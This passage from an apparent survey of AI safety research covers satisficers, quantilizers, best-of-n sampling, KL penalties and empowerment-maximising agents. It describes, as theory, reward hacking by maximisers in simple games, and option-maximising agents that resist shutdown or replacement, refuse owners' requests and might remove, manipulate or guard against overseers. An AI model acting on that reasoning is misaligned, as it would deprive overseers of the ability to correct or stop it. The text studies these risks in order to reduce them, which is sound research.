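Each row stands for two of the six permutations. With a threshold of 3, survival is more likely than death in two permutations and equally likely in the other four. So one-third of the permutations strictly favour survival for this satisficer, not two-thirds as Turner and Tadepalli state. The theorem still holds, because no permutation favours death.

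The average is the same in every column because each outcome takes each value equally often over the six permutations. An agent that chooses based only on the values therefore picks death a third of the time, as often as it picks the cherry or the apple. Even an agent that always picked the lowest-valued outcome would survive two-thirds of the time.

So if we know nothing about an agent's goal, lowering its threshold doesn't make it less likely to choose survival. But this is weak evidence that satisficers seek power in any ordinary sense, since an agent that picks outcomes at random shows the same tendency without seeking anything. Thorstad also expects many of his objections to the earlier power-seeking theorem to apply to its successors.

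Turner and Tadepalli's partial answer is that choosing outcomes at random differs from acting at random, just as driving to a random destination differs from turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man that moves at random soon meets a ghost, but one that picks a random ending and can reliably reach it usually has to stay alive on the way.

Changing an agent's rewards can redirect it only if it is competent enough to reach other outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no change to its rewards can send it anywhere else. Suppose a better algorithm can reach three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If a key in the first room is worth more than the sword, the agent takes the key and stays.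 If someone swaps the two values, it goes to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable in this way, and that powerful ones will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power. They add that the results give no cause for concern if the AI's goals are aligned with human interests.

Satisficing does weaken an agent's pursuit of its goal, whether the goal is good or bad. With a threshold of 7, the Pac-Man agent survives either always or never, depending on its values. With a threshold of 3, its chance of survival never falls below a half. If designers want an agent to accept shutdown and succeed in making shutdown the outcome it values most, a maximiser always accepts, but a satisficer with a threshold of 3 accepts only half the time, because another outcome is also good enough.

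The theorem also doesn't cover the searching agent, because that agent's choice depends on its search order as well as on the values. If the Pac-Man agent considers death first and has a threshold of 3, it accepts death whenever death is worth 10 or 5, so it survives in only two of the six permutations. It survives in four with a threshold of 7 and in none with a threshold of 0. Here a lower threshold does make the agent less attached to survival, as people tend to expect of a satisficer. The same would hold for a real system that considered ordinary, harmless plans first. But this effect depends on the order, and if a designer put the dangerous plans first, lowering the threshold would have the opposite effect.

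## Can the strength of optimisation be limited?

A satisficer's threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent will choose. A quantilizer uses a probability distribution to make that choice. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* explains that the designers supply a fraction q and a base distribution, which is a trusted spread of actions such as those a person might take. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q of the distribution.

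Suppose the manager of the paperclip factory chooses among four plans for the day. The table gives her odds of choosing each plan, and the odds for three agents whose goal is to make paperclips.

| Plan | Clips | Manager | Quantilizer, q = 10% | Quantilizer, q = 1% | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the neighbour's wire | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Run the machine late | 10 | 4% | 40% | 90% | 0 |
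| Work a normal day | 8 | 60% | 59% | 0 | 0 |
| Close early | 5 | 35.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quantilizer starts with the most productive plan and multiplies the probability that the manager would choose it by 1/q. It does the same for each next most productive plan until the total would pass 100%. The plan at the boundary gets whatever probability is left. With q = 10%, average output rises from 7.1 clips to 9.7, and the chance of theft rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. At q = 100%, the agent imitates the manager. As q approaches zero, it always picks the most productive plan she would ever consider.

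### Why the bound holds

Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. By construction, Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any harm that the utility function leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = E_D[c]/q

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent copied the base distribution. If one action in a million from the base is disastrous and q is 1 per cent, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per choice. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, or why.

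Taylor also proved that no rule with the same guaranteed limit on expected harm has higher expected utility than the quantilizer. If a rule makes some action 100 times as likely as in the base distribution, all the hidden harm might lie in that one action, and expected harm would then be 100 times as high. The limit a rule can guarantee therefore depends on the largest increase in probability it gives any action. Among rules that make no action more than 1/q times as likely, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility because it gives the best actions the full increase.

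This gives MIRI a reply to the worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because a quantilizer will rarely build one if people rarely would. Splitting a dangerous plan into a thousand trivial variants also doesn't make it more likely, since the variants divide the original plan's probability among them.

This approach also limits what the agent can achieve. With q = 1%, it does about as well as people do on their best day in a hundred, and it never tries a plan that the base distribution leaves out. Designers could lower q to one in a million to reach rarer and cleverer plans. But if one action in a million is disastrous, the bound then allows a disaster every time the agent acts.

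### Many choices in a row

A risk of 1 in 10,000 sounds small, but an agent may make thousands of choices. Over 1,000 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster can reach

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

compared with about 0.1 per cent for someone following the base distribution.

The quantilizer's risk relative to the manager's is much higher if a disaster takes several unusual steps. Suppose a fraud needs three, and the manager would independently take each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. She would commit the fraud one time in a billion. A 1% quantilizer might take each step one time in ten, and so commit the fraud one time in 1,000, a million times as often. In general, n steps can multiply the risk by (1/q)ⁿ. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle badly.

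An agent that quantilizes once, over complete policies, keeps the original factor of 1/q. However, the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* argues that simple quantilization soon becomes unworkable. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers a faster method, whose computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the Markov decision process. The method treats the unknown cost as a penalty within the reward function. This penalty would presumably miss a fraud whose steps are harmful only in combination, unless the states recorded the earlier steps.

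### What the base distribution must be like

The bound gives little protection if the base distribution often includes harmful actions. If the manager pours waste into the river one day in five, a 10% quantilizer may do so every day. It is also unclear where a suitable distribution would come from. A very accurate model of one manager on one morning might put nearly all its probability on the plan she is about to choose, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to select from. A cruder model would offer more variety, but some of it would reflect the model's mistakes rather than her judgement.

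The assumption that hidden effects are never good is just as important. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits what the designers want into an explicit reward, which they give to the agent, and an implicit reward I, which they leave out. He assumes that human demonstrations are good enough to keep the average of I at −k or above. If I can never exceed some positive number c, a quantilizer guarantees only that

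E_Q[I] ≥ −k/q − c(1 − q)/q

Suppose the manager carries out a safety check on 99 days in 100. The check is worth 1 point, but nobody thought to include it in the explicit reward. On the remaining day she skips it, makes a few more clips and causes 99 points of harm. Her average implicit reward is zero, so k = 0. But a 1% quantilizer selects only the days without the check and loses 99 points every time, the worst loss the formula allows.

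Carey shows that if hidden benefits have no upper limit but hidden harms do, either plain maximisation or plain imitation gives the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only exact imitation guarantees anything. That last case seems the most realistic for an agent acting freely in the world, where ordinary actions can have large effects in both directions. Quantilizers therefore look better suited to narrow tasks whose unlisted effects are mostly side-effects.

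Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games. Each quantilizer learned by imitating only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

- **Mountain Car:** the car should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. A maximising agent stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- **Hopper:** a simulated robot should hop forwards, but the proxy rewards leaning forwards. The maximiser leaned until it fell over.
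- **Video Pinball:** the proxy is the game's own score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximiser trapped it there indefinitely.

The quantilizers did better than the maximiser in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the 1% quantilizer did substantially better in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theory guaranteed anything. A shortage of data may partly explain the worse results, because the best 1 per cent of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games.

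### Best-of-n sampling

Quantilization is easy to approximate with a language model, which can serve as the base distribution. A developer can draw 1,000 answers, rank them with a reward model and return one of the top ten at random.

Best-of-n sampling, which returns the top answer out of n, is similar to quantilization. An answer can be returned only if it is among the n draws, so its probability is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same worst-case guarantee as a 1% quantilizer, but its answers rank slightly lower on average, at the 99.0th percentile of the base distribution compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer.

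Drawing more answers has rapidly diminishing benefits. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, when rewards are normally distributed, the best of N answers is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations better than a typical one, even if the selector can see the true reward. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises that limit from 3.0 to 4.3, but it raises the factor by which hidden harm can grow from 100 to 10,000.

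Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the point at which true reward peaks, and propose methods for setting n near it. They also introduce best-of-Poisson sampling, in which the number of draws is random. The method closely approximates the policy that gets the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence. By the same argument about draws, it multiplies any answer's probability by at most the average number of draws.

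### The KL penalty

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually limit it differently. They train the policy π to maximise

E[U] − β × KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

Here U is the proxy reward, π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(U/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. If one answer scores 10β more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 22,000, and this factor grows without limit as the gap in scores widens.

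KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of these increases, weighted by how often the new policy gives each answer. An enormous increase therefore barely affects it if the answer remains rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can make the penalty useless. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Personal wealth is roughly heavy-tailed, unlike human height. If U is heavy-tailed under the original model, then for any KL limit, however small, and any target, however high, some policy stays within the limit and has an average proxy reward above the target.

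For example, suppose the original model scores above t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, which gives an average score of 2. Now consider a policy that behaves like the original except that, for some large t, it scores above t with probability 10/t. Its average score is about 22, whichever large t we choose.

| t | Original chance of scoring above t | New chance | Increase | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
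|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 times | 0.60 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 times | 0.011 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million times | 0.00015 | 100 |

If the very high scores come from errors, the policy gains 20 points of proxy reward but no true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law. The name overstates the result, because the theorem implies only that the policy ends up no better than the original model, which need not involve terrible damage. But if the trillion-to-one answer were an act of sabotage, making it 10 million times as likely would barely increase the penalty.

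A cap on the increase prevents this. A 1% quantilizer can score above a million at most once in 10 billion answers, which adds only 0.0002 to its average score.

Even so, a cap doesn't make strong selection useful. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that picks at random among answers scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. They assumed that error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the chosen answers falls back to that of the original model, because a very high score is then almost always due to one huge error. A quantilizer with a very small q would therefore take on extra risk without improving the average true value. If the error is independent but has a very light tail, and true value has no upper limit, stricter selection makes the average true value grow without limit.

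### Are real errors heavy-tailed?

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. One with 7 billion parameters gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 outputs from a chat model, though its scores for random strings were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 but raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. A quantilizer with the same divergence could choose from the best 1 in 600,000 ordinary answers. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it doesn't rule out a rare answer with a huge score.

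This leaves a puzzle, because Gao and colleagues found that true reward eventually falls as optimisation continues, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent of true value. In one of their examples, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy makes errors only on answers whose true value lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with lucky errors, so as selection becomes stricter, average true value approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but answers with a true value near 1 need the smallest errors to pass a high threshold, so they come to dominate.)

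The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Developers can also rule out this kind of failure by capping the reward, though this may create a new error. For example, financial returns are themselves heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with capped rewards and losses would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Stricter alternatives

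Researchers have recently looked for limits that respond more strongly to large increases in probability. One option is to limit chi-squared divergence, which averages the factor by which probability increases, rather than its logarithm, and subtracts one. It is about 100 in every row of the table above, so a limit of 10 would exclude all three policies. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses it in a method that draws answers from the model and rejects some at random, with the odds set to limit the divergence. The method has guarantees about true performance, which earlier analyses of best-of-n lacked.

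*Best-of-Tails* (2026) also reports the argument that a KL penalty can be too weak. It stresses that all such methods, like quantilizers, work only if the original model already gives good answers a reasonable probability. Optimisation under a chi-squared limit or a cap can't find a brilliant answer that the model would almost never produce.

An alternative is to find and correct the proxy's errors, but this takes many labels, according to *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026). If the bad answers fall into K separate groups, covering them all takes on the order of K log K labelled examples, even if every example comes from a bad group. For 1,000 groups that is about 7,000 labels, and more in practice because most real samples would miss the bad groups. The paper proposes envelope sampling, which caps how far it can increase the weight of any answer. The cap also limits the computation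 needed for sampling.

### Aiming at a range

Quantilizers and penalised policies still treat more utility as better. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his collaborators in the SatisfIA project want agents that don't treat it that way. Their agents have an aspiration, a target value or range for the expected total of some quantity. The project's example is keeping global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

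*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* illustrates the simplest version with a household robot that should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of arriving in time, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three or six apples. The robot proceeds as follows.

1. For each action, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that would still be possible. These are 3 to 6 apples for walking, 2 to 4 for the bus and 0 for staying at home.
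2. It gives each action its own target, which is the possible value closest to 2.5. The targets are 3, 2.5 and 0.
3. It picks one action whose target is at most 2.5 and one whose target is at least 2.5.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with odds that make the average target 2.5.
5. It acts, sees what happens, moves its target to the same relative position in the new range of possible totals, and repeats the process.

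If the robot chooses to randomise between staying and walking in step 3, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys three apples. If it chooses the bus, its target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. At the market, the range is 3 to 6, so its new target is 3.75, and it buys six apples a quarter of the time and three otherwise. Either way, it gets 2.5 apples on average over the whole plan.

In general, if the robot's model of the world is correct and the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals possible at the start, the expected total equals the target. The proof works backwards from the last step, using the fact that the odds in step 4 and the rescaling in step 5 both preserve the average.

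Like the limits on Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer, the guarantee covers only the average. The robot's designers point out that an agent could also hit any feasible target on average by flipping a weighted coin and then either maximising or minimising. If asked to restore the pre-industrial temperature, such an agent might randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm is meant to favour intermediate actions, but it doesn't always avoid extremes. If an agent takes an action whose range doesn't include the current target, it behaves like a maximiser or a minimiser from then on. For instance, the robot that walks to the market buys as few apples as it can.

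*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* extends the algorithm to several quantities at once. The quantities can be probabilities, so the factory's owner could ask for at least a 95 per cent chance of filling an order and at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a fire. This method limits only the harms she lists, while a quantilizer with a sound base distribution also limits harms that nobody listed.

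An aspiration, or target range, with no effective upper limit is equivalent to a satisficer's threshold. But the algorithm can narrow the range as it runs, so an agent that starts as a satisficer may later rule out the highest totals.

### What picks among acceptable actions?

Step 3 lets the agent choose its candidate actions by any rule, and the SatisfIA researchers want to use this freedom to make the agent safer. The simplest rule is to choose at random, on the grounds that a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This helps only if harmful ways of reaching the target are rare. If half the acceptable plans damage the river, a random choice will often damage it.

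They therefore propose several scores for comparing actions. One favours low variance in the total, which would count against the coin flip between an ice age and a hothouse. Another uses KL divergence to measure how far the agent departs from a default policy, perhaps learned by watching people. Like the KL penalty on language models, this score could stay small even if a very rare action became far more likely.

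The most unusual score is disordering potential. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. If H(s) is the disordering potential of a state, then

H(s) = log Σ e^(H(s, a))

where the sum runs over the available actions, and H(s, a) adds the randomness of an action's immediate result to the average potential of the states that follow. An agent that can set one switch to either of two positions has a potential of 1 bit. An agent that can set ten such switches has a potential of 10 bits, because 1,024 combinations are possible. A low score means that the agent has little power to disrupt things, so this criterion works against the tendency to keep options open.

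The researchers advise against minimising any of these scores, since that would bring back the problems of maximisation in another form. Instead, they combine the scores and make the probability of choosing an action fall exponentially as its combined score gets worse. Heitzig later used a similar soft choice rule in a design for an agent that increases human power.

The evidence for these agents is still limited. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes an early version that learned from experience instead of planning with a known model. It showed promise in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among a few uncertain pay-offs, but fell short in more complex settings. The proof for the later planning algorithm assumes a correct model and a finite world in which no state ever recurs. The SatisfIA researchers also acknowledge that a ban on maximising would require a ban on causing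 others to maximise, which they leave outside the project's scope.

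## What does an agent do when it maximises its own options?

The SatisfIA researchers try to limit how much an agent could disrupt the world. Other researchers have built self-directed option maximisers, which are agents that seek as much influence over their own future as possible. The aim is usually to give a robot or a simulated animal something sensible to do when it has no assigned task. Most of these agents are simple enough for researchers to trace their behaviour back to the formula they maximise.

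### Empowerment

The best-known formula is for empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, they point out that status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money gives a person more things to do, and a good position in the board game Othello gives a player more moves. Empowerment is meant to capture what these have in common. It treats the agent's actions as a message, and what the agent later senses as the message that arrives:

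E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ is the agent's sensor reading after the last of them. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information the reading provides about which sequence the agent chose. "Max" means we assign the possible sequences the probabilities that make I as large as possible. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity.

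If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, and can sense where it is. In an open cell it has five possible next positions, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls, which leaves three possible positions and an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A dead agent ends up in the same state whatever it does, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, which is zero.

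The number of bits rises when the agent looks further ahead. In five steps on an open grid, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues found that adding a box the agent can push raises this to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. The box adds nothing if the agent can't sense it.

Noise lowers empowerment even when the agent can still reach every cell. Suppose the floor is slippery, and half the time the agent makes one of the five moves at random instead of the one it chose. It then reaches the intended cell 60 per cent of the time and each of the other four 10 per cent of the time. Mutual information is the variety of the results minus the variety due to chance, which here is 2.32 − 1.77 = 0.55 bits. The agent would therefore prefer a dry corner where it can reliably reach only three cells.

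Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) stress in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that the agent only calculates how it could affect the world.

### Variety without control

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a related idea from physics. They consider every path that a system might take from its present state X over the next τ seconds, and measure how varied the paths are by their entropy:

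S(X, τ) = −k Σ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X)

The sum (strictly an integral) runs over all the paths, and k is a physical constant. A causal entropic force then pushes the system in whichever direction raises S fastest, with a strength set by a "temperature" T:

F = T ∇S(X, τ)

Unlike empowerment, S doesn't depend on whether the agent can control which path it takes. The force disappears if nothing in the system or its surroundings is random.

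The maximum occupancy principle, from Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, rewards an agent for using its options. The agent maximises

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ (α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)) ]

where H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of its choice of action at step t, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the state that follows. The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts, and γ makes later steps count for less. An agent that always did the same predictable thing would score zero, however many alternatives it had.

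The table compares the three measures, in bits, for a single step on different floors. The path entropy values are for an agent that moves at random.

| Floor | Empowerment | Path entropy | Maximum occupancy, α = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Slippery half the time | 0.55 | 2.32 | 4.09 |
| Every move random | 0 | 2.32 | 4.64 |

So an agent of the third kind can be attracted to noise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which the agent acts once, and can read something informative or take a noisy action with two equally likely results. The best policy weights each action by e raised to the entropy of its result. The weight is 1 for reading and 2 for the noisy action, so the agent reads only a third of the time. Setting β to zero removes this attraction. Even without that change, a long-sighted agent may avoid noise that makes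 food hard to reach.

### What the simulated agents did

Wissner-Gross and Freer applied their force to simple mechanical systems. A particle moved to the middle of its box, the position from which it had the most varied paths. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it. A disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, freeing a third disc trapped inside. In the last simulation, two discs in separate compartments pulled a string at the same time and brought an object within reach of both. The researchers had not programmed tool use or cooperation as a goal, but they had designed the puzzles so that these opened up more paths.

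Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave their agent a limited store of energy and put it in a building with four rooms, each containing food. It roamed through all four rooms but went almost straight to the food when its energy ran low. An empowerment maximiser in the same building went back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source. In another test, a simulated mouse led a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise 90 per cent of the time.

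Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extended the principle to agents that can't see whether food is available until they reach it. With food in two opposite corners of a small grid, the maximum occupancy agent travelled between the corners 13.3 times per thousand steps. An active inference agent, which seeks information and preferred states, made 3.8 trips when tuned to live about as long. The empowerment maximiser stayed near one corner, partly because it looked only five steps ahead and the other corner was eight steps away, so the result doesn't show that empowerment always keeps an agent in one place. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 research agenda, does give a general reason to expect this behaviour, noting that an agent can score well by staying in a small area with many states to switch between.

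The agents that maximised occupancy or empowerment didn't have survival as an explicit goal, but they had reason to stay alive because death ends both variety and control. Kiefer (2025) argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that the maximum occupancy agent's purposeful behaviour depends on this implicit drive to survive.

For two decades, researchers could maximise empowerment only in fairly simple worlds. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, maximised it in Crafter, a game in which a character gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They first trained the agent to behave in many different ways, called "skills", and trained a classifier to guess from the outcome which skill the agent had used. Where the classifier guesses well, the agent can reliably choose between many futures. They then trained a second policy to go to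 such places.

This agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. It dodged or killed zombies and skeletons, and early in training it built a shelter out of plants and tables. It typically unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used no outside reward. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

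The agent's behaviour depended heavily on what the researchers counted as an outcome. In Crafter they counted only its inventory, because an agent that valued control over its own health might learn to make itself ill. In another test, a simulated ant went to the middle of its arena when the researchers counted its own position and joints, but walked up to a ball when they counted only the ball's position.

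### Why such an agent could be dangerous

Klyubin and colleagues offered "keep your options open" as a rule for when everything else is equal. On that reading, empowerment is a sensible default for an agent with nothing better to do, but it becomes dangerous when it is the agent's whole goal. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses it as a default, to prepare an agent for tasks it will receive later.

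An ordinary agent wants money or power only as a means to something else, and modest desires or other concerns may hold it back. An agent that wants only options has neither restraint. We can predict that it will seek power without a theorem about most goals, because we have given it power as its goal. Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* observed that Wissner-Gross and Freer's theory reverses the usual science-fiction plot, in which a system becomes intelligent and then tries to take over. In their theory, a system becomes intelligent by trying to control its future.

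It is less clear whether such an agent would always seek more options. With n steps and a fixed set of actions, empowerment can't exceed n times the logarithm of the number of actions. For five steps and five moves the limit is 11.6 bits, and the simulated agents did settle down once they had found a good position. But in another 2005 paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent can also become more empowered by changing its own sensors and actuators. A second arm or a fleet of drones would raise the limit. An agent able to add to itself might therefore keep doing so for as long as it could find materials, since each doubling of the number of outcomes it can reliably bring about adds another bit of empowerment.

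Its owner might also get very little work out of it. If the factory agent promises to deliver ten clips and is certain to keep its word, it gives up 65 of its 66 futures. It would agree only if the payment opened up more futures than it gave up, and once paid, it would have a reason to break the promise. Ji and colleagues describe one of their policies as accruing power and the skills as spending it, but the skills ran only because the training procedure switched to them. The accruing policy does use up wood to build a table, because the table lets it make more things.

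Anyone who can switch the agent off directly threatens what it values. Suppose the agent has 10 bits of empowerment every day and gives each day 99 per cent of the weight of the day before. If nobody can switch it off, its future is worth 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000 bits. If its owner has a 1 per cent chance of switching it off each day, that value falls by almost half, to 10/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 503 bits.

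*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) generalises this argument. If an agent is sure of its goal and sees no benefit in being corrected, then anyone able to override it lowers its chance of success, unless the goal depends on that person's welfare. The agent might remove its overseers, obey them, make itself indispensable or influence them, depending on which sets its goal back least. A weak agent may do best by obeying, while a strong one might leave most people alone and manage only the few with access to the switch. The existing simulations don't test any of this, and an agent that looks five steps ahead wouldn't account for a switch that someone might use next week.

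### Would it keep other people around?

A more hopeful argument is that an option-maximising agent would preserve a diverse world out of self-interest, even if it didn't care about anybody. An agent that can't predict what it will need should be reluctant to close off possibilities, and many possibilities exist only because other minds invent things and try approaches that the agent would not have thought of. Wiping them out, or forcing them all to behave alike, would destroy a source of new options.

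This protects people only if their existence adds more to the agent's options than it takes away. Suppose the neighbour in the next workshop knows how to bend wire into hooks. With hooks as well as clips, nails and plain wire, ten coils would allow 286 final stocks instead of 66. If the neighbour wants some wire in return for bending the hooks, the agent gains as long as she takes no more than four coils, because the remaining six still allow 84 stocks. If she takes five, the agent is left with 56, fewer than the 66 it would have without her. Once the agent has learned to make hooks itself, every coil she uses only reduces its options.

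An inventor might invent something else next year, so an uncertain agent has some reason to keep her. But it has no reason to let her use more wire than her inventions are worth to it, or to let her near the off switch. It might get most of the benefit by keeping a small group of inventors under guard.

Simulations with several agents give the argument mixed support. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) linked two motorised pendulums with an elastic cord and had each maximise its own empowerment, treating the other's movements as noise. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one down through the cord. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a much stronger pendulum had when it dominated. The stronger motor,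 rather than dominance, may explain part of that difference. Still, in this model one agent's independent movements can only reduce the other's control, unless they happen to move the other into a better position.

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents, each trying to control its own heading. The flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, whereas under the usual flocking rules all the agents end up facing the same way and have less individual control. The agents were equally strong, and none dominated. In an earlier model by other researchers, agents maximised the number of different views they could reach, and they stayed together and flew in the same direction. Presumably an agent that lost its neighbours would have had less to see, so staying with others can benefit an agent, depending on what it senses.

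Other examples of apparent sociability are weaker evidence. Wissner-Gross and Freer's two discs cooperated, but neither could have got the object alone. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (Mann and Garnett, 2014) models eight agents choosing between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, but the agents don't know which is which. If they choose so as to keep the group's futures as varied as possible, all eight take the same door 17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent if each flips a coin. But this rule concerns the group's futures rather than each agent's own, and the model has no clear way to represent conflicting preferences, so we can't infer from it what a selfish agent would do.

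Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report a basic form of altruism in an agent that could open a fence to let its pet roam. The agent kept the fence open about half the time with β at zero, and nearly all the time with β equal to α. However, the pet moved at random, and the agent valued the unpredictability of the pet's position. It would have done the same for a bouncing ball. Predictable behaviour, such as a neighbour opening her workshop at nine every morning, would add almost nothing to the agent's score.

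Empowerment has the opposite bias, favouring obedient people over erratic ones. A person who reliably does whatever the agent tells her adds to its empowerment, just as the box it can push does, while a person whose behaviour it can't predict is a source of noise. Neither measure values people's choices for being their own.

The appeal to uncertainty also fits a self-directed option maximiser less well than an agent that is unsure what its goal should be. An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to let people correct it, as in the assistance game, and Clark accepts that his argument doesn't apply to such an agent under suitable conditions. A self-directed option maximiser may not know which options will turn out to be useful, but it is certain that it wants them for itself. Its uncertainty therefore gives people some protection while they are useful and hard to replace, and the least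 protection when the agent is most capable.

### Compared with a paperclip maximiser

The two kinds of agent would behave similarly in some situations and very differently in others.

| Situation | Paperclip maximiser | Self-directed option maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| It has ten coils of wire | Bends them all | Keeps them as wire |
| Its owner asks for one clip | Makes the clip, and then nine more | Refuses, unless obeying opens more futures than the clip closes |
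| Its neighbour has wire that it could safely take | Takes the wire and uses it up | Takes the wire and stores it |
| A better machine could replace it | Steps aside if this means more clips | Resists, because another machine's options aren't its own |
| People regain control a year later | They find clips | They find wire |

The paperclip maximiser values survival only as a means of getting more clips. It would let its owner melt it down if that produced the most clips, and people could bargain with it by offering clips in return for good behaviour. The option maximiser values its own future options by definition, so no number of clips and no successor, however capable, can make up for being switched off. It might still accept a bargain that gave it more resources, but this would give it more of the power that people have most reason to withhold.

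The option maximiser destroys less than the clip maximiser because it has a reason to avoid irreversible changes and to keep materials in a form it can still use in many ways. Some of those uses might also suit people. How much this helps people depends on whether they can ever get the materials back. While the store is locked, the owner can use neither wire nor clips, and the option maximiser has a stronger reason than the clip maximiser to keep her from getting the key.

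## Can an agent be made to leave existing options intact?

Unlike an option maximiser, an option-preserving agent has an ordinary task, such as sweeping a floor, and typically loses points for destroying options along the way. Researchers developed such agents mainly between 2018 and 2020 to deal with side effects, changes an agent makes that its task doesn't require. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room can't list everything it should leave alone, such as vases and cables.

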